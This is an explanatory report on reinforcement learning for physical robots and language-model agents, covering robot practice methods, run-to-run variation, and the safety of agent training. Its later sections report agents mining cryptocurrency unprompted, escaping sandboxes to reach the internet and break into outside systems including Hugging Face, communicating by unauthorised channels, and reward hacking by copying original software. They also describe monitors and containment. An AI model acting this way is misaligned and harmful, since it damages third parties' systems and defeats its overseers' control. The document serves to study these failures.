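The tasks included inserting computer memory, assembling furniture and fitting a timing belt. Most took between 1 and 2.5 hours of training, after which the success rate was close to 100%. On average, the policies succeeded about twice as often as policies trained only to imitate people. However, each policy handled only one task, and every new task needed another period of supervision.

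Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, used human corrections to train a much larger network in *π\*0.6: A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025). A VLA, or *vision-language-action model*, is a network trained on large amounts of robot data that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The company's method, RECAP, combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human corrections. A value function estimates whether each action improved the chance of success. The network learns from both good and bad actions, labeled as such, and is prompted for only good ones when the robot is in use.

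Physical Intelligence reports that RECAP more than doubled hourly completions on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. In one demonstration, a robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours. These figures show that the trained policy was better than earlier ones, but they don't measure how much the results of a second training run would differ.

### Practice on real robots in autumn 2026

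Three projects published in September and October 2026 tried to reduce the human labour. All three started with a vision-language-action model that could already do part of the task, which avoids the most dangerous stage of learning, when a policy acts almost at random.

Su, Yang and colleagues (2026) present a method called PARTS in *From Pretraining to Proficiency*. People first identify the steps at which the original policy tends to fail. The method then trains a small network for each of these steps and leaves the original policy unchanged. Each network can only add a limited correction to the original movement. When a robot sorted LEGO bricks, for example, the correction changed only how far the gripper closed.

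After 17 minutes of practice, the robot sorted 82% of the LEGO bricks before the deadline, up from 54%. Success at moving a cable from one socket to another rose from 50% to 95% after 29 minutes. Success at putting two earbuds into their case rose fourfold. Su and colleagues report a combined rise from 32% to 61% for the LEGO and earbud tasks. These figures appear to average the share of bricks sorted with an earbud success rate that rose from 10% to only 40%.

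Each result comes from 20 attempts, so the 19 successes on the cable task are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 76% to 99%. After some rounds, an operator also chose which saved policy to continue training, and the main text doesn't include the number of seeds. With the same amount of robot time, a rival method that adjusted the whole original network performed worse at the end than at the start.

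Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, removed most of the resetting. Their system, FIND, uses tasks that undo one another, such as opening and closing a drawer. After each attempt, a vision-language model identifies which tasks are possible given the state of the table, and favours those with poor recent results. It also judges from photographs whether the attempt succeeded.

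Like PARTS, FIND adds a limited correction to the output of an unchanged policy. It uses the correction only if the corrected action's estimated value exceeds the original's by a set margin. In a representative run, the robot made 456 attempts in six hours. A person had to rearrange the objects 30 times, or about once every 12 minutes, usually because the robot had dropped something in an awkward position.

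FIND is unusual among real-robot projects in repeating the whole training process with five seeds. Average success over eight tasks rose from 55% to 71.9%, based on 20 attempts per task for each of the five policies. By the system's own count of recent attempts, final success was 70.4%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points between runs. If this count covers the latest 20 attempts at each task, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 3.6 points. The runs therefore seem to have ended at fairly similar levels, though five are too few to rule out that training occasionally fails.

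The largest project, *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), used up to 96 robots. Robots working on the same task shared their experience and received the same updated policy. When a robot failed, the system searched the fleet's successful attempts for moments that resembled the last few seconds before the failure. It then trained the policy to imitate what the successful robots did in those moments. The robots learned by trial and error, but the system updated the policy by imitation, without a value function or a policy gradient.

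The researchers tested the policies on two robots that had taken no part in collecting the data, with 120 attempts per task.

| Task | Robots used in training | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Plugging in a phone charger | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Packing a phone box | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

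On all five tasks, the final policies succeeded more often than people operating the same robots by remote control. The starting policies had learned from human demonstrations and corrections. In the fleet stage, people stopped giving corrections but still labelled every attempt as a success or failure, reset the scene and watched for danger.

With only eight robots, practice made the policies for the stool and the phone box worse than the ones they started from. Results also depended heavily on settings. With 16 robots packing phone boxes, changing how long the system remembered earlier failures lowered success from 86.7% to 70.8%. The error bars in *Learning from Fleet Experience* account for chance in the test attempts but not in training, so some of that gap could come from variation between training runs.

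The day-long run with 96 robots produced 9,834 attempts. Twenty-two robots had a total of 30 faults, of which 19 began with a computer or network problem and 9 with hardware such as joints, batteries or sensors. Faults took up only 1.3% of the robots' time. The paper doesn't separate ordinary wear from damage caused by the policy's own movements, and there is no count of broken objects or robots for either PARTS or FIND. These are important omissions because the method is meant to make practice on real machines acceptable.

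### The four answers compared

| Case | Where the trial and error happened | What enforced the limits | How engineers handled differences between runs | Learning in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiller plants | On the plant, in 5% of steps | Fixed rules, cautious predictions, operators and the old controller | Ten networks and a set of tests; spread not reported | Yes, daily |
| Server rooms in China | Nowhere; the policy learned from records | Penalties in training and a gradual rollout | Not reported | No |
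| Meta's data centres | In a simulator | Temperature limits in training | Not reported | Not reported |
| Fusion plasmas | In a simulator, or a model learned from past experiments | Penalties in training and the machine's own protection | Testing in simulation was possible before use | No |
| Figure's humanoids | In a simulator | Not described | Not reported | No |
| HIL-SERL and π\*0.6 | Mostly on real robots | A person ready to take over | Corrections steered failing runs; spread not reported | Between periods of use |
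| PARTS | On a real robot, in the difficult steps | Small corrections only | An operator picked some of the policies | No |
| FIND | On a real robot | Small corrections only, with a fallback to the original policy | Five seeds, with the spread reported | Yes |
| 96-robot fleet | On real robots | People watching | No repeated training runs reported | Yes, until testing |

Most of these projects protected the machine with multiple ordinary engineering safeguards, and few relied on a constrained learning algorithm like those in the Safety Gym tests. They gave far less attention to run-to-run variation, which only FIND measured across complete training runs.

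### Can better simulators replace practice on real machines?

Robotics researchers disagree about how much learning will have to happen on real hardware. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robots to follow the path of language models, which first imitated huge amounts of text and then improved through reinforcement learning. Vedder thinks that people can't keep correcting robots by hand for every new task, and that the winning approach will build conventional simulators from real-world data, train a policy in them and transfer it back to the robot.

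The difficulty of collecting real data supports this view. In *How to Train Your Robot*, Potter (2026) notes that robots have no stock of data comparable to the text available to language models. Recording a demonstration usually requires a robot and a person to steer it, and Potter understands that only a fraction of the recordings turn out to be useful. The 96 robots worked for a combined 660 hours in their day-long run, while Figure's simulator produced years of experience in a few hours. A simulator also makes it easy to train 20 policies and discard the failures.

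The argument against training in simulation is that simulators are inaccurate. Zhan and colleagues argue that heat flow in a server room is too complex to simulate accurately at a reasonable cost, and that policies trained in simulation have had little success in real data centres. Meta's pilot is a counterexample, though its policy set only the airflow, while the policy used by Zhan and colleagues controlled up to 22 fan speeds and valves. Fang and colleagues say that pretrained robot policies often fail because of local details such as the camera angle, the robot's calibration or the way objects touch. Practice in the actual workspace automatically includes these details.

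How well a policy transfers from the simulator to the machine depends largely on how the simulator is wrong. Domain randomisation can compensate for an inaccurate parameter, such as the friction under a foot, which may be why walking was an early success. It can't make up for an effect that the simulator leaves out, such as the way a particular fabric creases. At least one company, Figure, has also not published evidence that the policies that do best in its simulator do best on its robots.

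Simulation and real-world practice can also be combined. PARTS needed less than half an hour of practice on two of its tasks because the original policy could already do most of what they required, and that policy could have been trained in a simulator. Real-world practice would then correct the remaining failures. The policy for packing phone boxes failed in 21% of attempts before the fleet began to practise and in 2% afterwards. Training in a simulator could have achieved the same improvement only if the simulator reproduced whatever was causing those failures.

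## Do the same obstacles arise when language-model agents are trained by reinforcement learning?

Safety constraints and high variance are also obstacles when language-model agents are trained by reinforcement learning, even though these agents have no bodies. Like the robots that packed phone boxes, a language-model agent starts reinforcement learning with a policy that can already do part of the job. Developers first train a network to predict huge amounts of text, which is called pretraining, and then let it practise tasks such as fixing software and reward it for success.

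The policy is the language model. The state is the text so far, including the instructions, the model's own reasoning and the output of its tools. Each action is a *token*, a word or piece of a word, and some sequences of tokens form tool calls that run a program or edit a file. *Let It Flow* (2025), a report by a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, describes training an agent called ROME in episodes of many turns. In each turn, the agent acts and reads the result. When the episode ends, a grading step gives the whole episode one score, for example by testing the code the agent wrote.

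A *sandbox*, a sealed computer environment that runs the agent's commands, takes the place of the simulator. ROME's system can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once, and if an agent damages the files in one, the damage stays there. But unlike a simulated robot's movements, the agent's commands are real. They run on real computers, and the sandbox may have openings to live systems that its designers overlooked.

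Pretraining also changes exploration. A network with random weights, choosing among 100,000 tokens, would have a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of writing a particular ten-token command, so it would learn almost nothing and do almost no harm. A pretrained model writes working commands from the start, so it finds rewards much sooner. Because its training data includes text about computer security, it can also try things that a random policy would never stumble on.

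### Unrequested mining at Alibaba

The team first noticed trouble with ROME when a firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. They suspected a misconfiguration or an outside intruder. But the alerts recurred over several runs, and their times matched episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code.

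The agent had been using the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. No prompt had included instructions to do this, and the tasks didn't require it. The mining took computing power away from training, raised costs and exposed the company to legal risk.

The team describes the mining as a side effect of tool use under reinforcement learning. Its evidence shows when the mining happened, but not that training had taught the model to do it. Nothing in the account suggests that mining raised the agent's score, so it may have been exploration by a model that already knew how to mine. Better containment can deal with a stray exploratory action, but if the reward encourages the action, the developer also has to change the reward.

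### When training rewards the wrong behaviour

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports evidence of the second problem from a training run in which agents increasingly probed beyond the bounds of their tasks, for instance by looking for hidden files or grading code. Training then reinforced this behaviour. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software obtained the original, copied it and received a high reward. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the agents learned to probe when the tools they were meant to use were missing or broken.

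Earning a reward in a way the designer did not intend is called *reward hacking*. A simple calculation shows how it can spread. Suppose an agent tries a forbidden shortcut in one attempt out of 1,000, and each update uses 256 attempts. The chance that an update includes the shortcut at all is

1 − 0.999²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.23

About one run in ten would still not have tried the shortcut after nine updates. Once the shortcut earns a reward, it becomes more common. If a single parameter determines the probability p that the policy takes the shortcut instead of doing the work honestly, the average gradient is p(1 − p) times the difference in reward, which is 250 times as large at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.001. Reward hacking can therefore stay rare for a long time and then become common quickly, at a point that differs from run to run.

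*Countdown-Code* (2026) measured this effect in small models by training them in an environment where they could cheat, then giving them a separate programming test. One model's rate of reward hacking on the test was 3% after imitating examples and 17% after reinforcement learning. Another model's rate rose from 3% before this training to 38% after it.

The OpenAI run with the increased probing contributed to the research model that was mainly responsible for a July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The intrusion happened during evaluations, not training. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had given them fewer safeguards than its released products have. The agents broke into other companies' systems while looking for ways to pass the test. OpenAI says the behaviour reinforced in training may have contributed to the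 intrusion.

The test also gave the agents tasks they could not finish. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. The agents had found an unauthorised way to communicate, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. An agent rewarded only for success has no incentive to stop working on a task it cannot finish.

OpenAI missed early warnings. An internal team had noticed agents getting unauthorised internet access in late May. The company already had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it was not using them on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

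### Two pauses in training

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, starting in late July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says the company slowed down because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach its "Critical" level of hacking ability. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns.

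Work resumed in stages. OpenAI isolated its sandboxes more strictly and required monitoring whenever its more capable models were trained by reinforcement learning with tools. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the models it covers. Smaller training runs continued under these rules, but the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that some smaller experimental runs were still waiting on 1 September.

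On 20 September, an agent working on an information-search task again reached the internet without permission, and OpenAI halted the training of its most advanced models for a second time. OpenAI said it would restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap in its network controls and carrying out further attack tests (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*).

Training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says that the company now uses environments with no internet access. Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to break out, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system in a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them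 that it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

### A cost model learned from people

Constrained learning tries to change what an agent does rather than limit what it can reach, as containment does. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied the constrained Markov decision process to language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model trains to score well on it. A single score has to combine helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict when a user asks for something dangerous.

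Dai and colleagues asked people to judge the two separately. One set of judgements trained a reward model R for helpfulness. The other trained a cost model C for harm, using comparisons between answers as well as labels saying whether each answer was harmful at all. The labels give the cost a meaningful zero, with harmful answers above it and harmless ones below. For prompts x and answers y, the task is then to

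maximise E[ R(x, y) ] subject to E[ C(x, y) ] ≤ d

A Lagrange multiplier adjusts the weight on harm during training. After three rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model's share of harmful answers on the researchers' test prompts fell from 53% to about 2.5%.

Like any limit on expected cost, this one lets harmless answers offset harmful ones. If nine answers have a cost of −1 and a tenth has a cost of 8, the average is −0.1, which meets a limit of zero. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) address this in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* by applying the constraint to each prompt separately.

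Agents raise a further difficulty because their commands can cause harm, not just the text of their answers. The ROME team grouped the risks into security, obedience to limits and honesty. It then planted hazards in ordinary tasks, such as an incentive to change protected system files, and produced examples of safe behaviour for later training. OpenAI is improving its reward models to detect unsafe behaviour. It is also adding graders that assess how an agent completed a task and reward the agent for stopping safely or reporting that a task is broken.

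These measures mostly make safety part of the reward again, so the developer again has to decide how much a violation should count against success. Hard limits come from outside the policy. The sandbox restricts what an agent can reach, and in released versions of Astra, monitors can stop an action that looks unauthorised, much as a safety filter would.

OpenAI reports progress on the policy itself. It built a test from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation, with tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went after the targets in 56% of tests when it ran without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. But the test reproduces a kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI already knew about. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) shows why unknown kinds matter. It adapted simple grid worlds designed for deep reinforcement learning, in which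 the agent sees a reward but not a safety score that the researchers track. Training reliably raised the reward but did not improve the safety score, and sometimes lowered it.

### Seeds in testing and seeds in training

Language models' scores also vary when the same test is repeated. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) gave nine small models the same mathematics tests 20 times, changing only the random seed used to sample tokens. The standard deviation of the scores ranged from 5 to 15 percentage points. The models were already trained, so this variation is between episodes, not between training runs.

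Much of it comes from short tests. One test, AIME 2024, has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. If a model had a 30% chance of solving each question, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 30) ≈ 0.084

or 8.4 points. Averaging ten tests would reduce this to 2.6. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for such small tests. They also found that moving the same model to different hardware could shift its score by up to 8%.

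Several published gains from reinforcement learning disappeared on retesting. Open-RS1, for example, averaged 28.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for the model it started from. But DeepScaleR reached 37.0% and improved significantly across the tests. The models were from early 2025 and had at most 7 billion parameters, so the results are better evidence about testing methods than about what reinforcement learning can do now.

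Separate training runs often end with similar average scores:

| Study | Model size (parameters) | Training runs | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) | 32 billion | 3 per setting | standard deviation of 0.5 points or less |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 7 billion | 3 per setting | standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.0 points |
| *MLToolBench*, unfamiliar tasks | 35 billion | 3 | standard deviation of 1.0 point |
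| *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) | 8 billion | 3, one with a different learning rate | spread of about 1.6 to 2.0 points |

This is much less than the spread for many simulated robots. A likely reason is that all the runs in a comparison start from the same capable model, whereas a robot policy often starts from random weights.

Agents with similar scores can also behave differently. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained an agent for accuracy with three random seeds and tested how far its behaviour depended on its reasoning. The measured effect was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so its sign depended on the seed. The differences between runs were larger than those between two reward functions.

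Training can also vary between seeds without reinforcement learning. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a 35-billion-parameter model learned from fixed examples, and its results varied more between three seeds than between any of the data or training methods tested. All three runs still reasoned in Greek, as intended, and at similar length, so changing the seed can affect some properties of a model without affecting others.

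### Why training runs become unstable

Language-model agents can attempt exactly the same task many times, which helps reduce noise. A popular family of methods samples perhaps 16 answers to each problem and uses their average reward as the baseline, so no value network is needed. If four answers are right, the average is 0.25, so the right answers count as +0.75 and the wrong ones as −0.25. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, the problem contributes nothing to the update.

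Other sources of trouble are specific to large systems. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, examine several of them. One program generates the answers quickly, and a second computes the updates. Both use the same weights, but they round numbers differently and assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Training corrects for such differences with a ratio of probabilities, as in off-policy evaluation. If the ratio were 1.001 for every token, then over a whole answer of 10,000 tokens it would be

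1.001¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 22,000

Practical methods cap the ratio or apply it to each token separately, but small mismatches still harm training. When Khatri and colleagues computed the final layer at higher precision in both programs, the model's estimated maximum success rate rose from 52% to 61%.

The program that generates answers may also be several updates behind, so the model learns from answers produced by an older policy. Khatri and colleagues got the best results by allowing a lag of up to eight updates. Answers can also grow longer during training, which they prevented by cutting off the reasoning and making the model give its final answer. Some designs were stable in short runs but broke down after about 4,000 GPU-hours, so a successful small trial doesn't guarantee that a design will work at a larger scale.

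For long tasks with many tool calls, the ROME team made training more stable by assigning credit to whole chunks of interaction instead of individual tokens.

### Have large runs become predictable?

The average score of a large run has become fairly predictable if the training method is stable. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the success rate R after an amount of computing C:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

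R₀ is the starting success rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed for half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 1, a run that reached half its gain after 10,000 GPU-hours would reach two thirds of it after 20,000.

A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run closely predicted the results up to 100,000. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the results well up to 45,000. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that such predictions were highly reliable for mathematics up to twice the compute used for the fit, but less reliable for programming and planning, where training was noisier.

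These curves predict the later part of a run from its earlier part, but they don't predict what would happen with a new seed. They also describe success on problems like those used in training, and that score can rise smoothly while the share of reward hacking grows.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict the hacking itself. They did 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes and recorded the first update at which the model cheated in at least half of its attempts. This point varied a lot between repeated runs of the same recipe, and models that cheated more at the start did not always reach it sooner.

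One simulator leaves out the network and tracks only the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack or another outcome on each problem. It was fitted to ten runs of a small model and used to predict runs of a model about seven times as large. Its estimates of when hacking typically takes over were off by 11% on average, compared with 24% for estimates from five real runs of the same recipe. The simulator also found an order of problems that let training continue almost twice as long before hacking took over. But the models were small, and the method can only predict hacking that a detector recognises.

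### Cheap copies and distant harm

A developer can copy a language-model agent thousands of times at little cost and start every copy from the same state. Unlike in robot training, nobody has to put parts back on a table, and no gearbox wears out. However, robots in a fleet differ slightly, while the copies are identical, so if one has a weakness, they may all act on it when they meet the same opportunity.

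A robot that fails usually harms only things within its reach, but an agent with a way out of its sandbox can reach the computers of people who know nothing about the experiment. Reuters reported that by late October 2026, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Some of the incidents Kahn describes affected government websites in the United States and Australia. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

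Training many policies and keeping the best one is of limited use for language-model agents. The largest runs cost too much to repeat 20 times, and discarding a bad run doesn't undo what its agents have already done to other people's systems.
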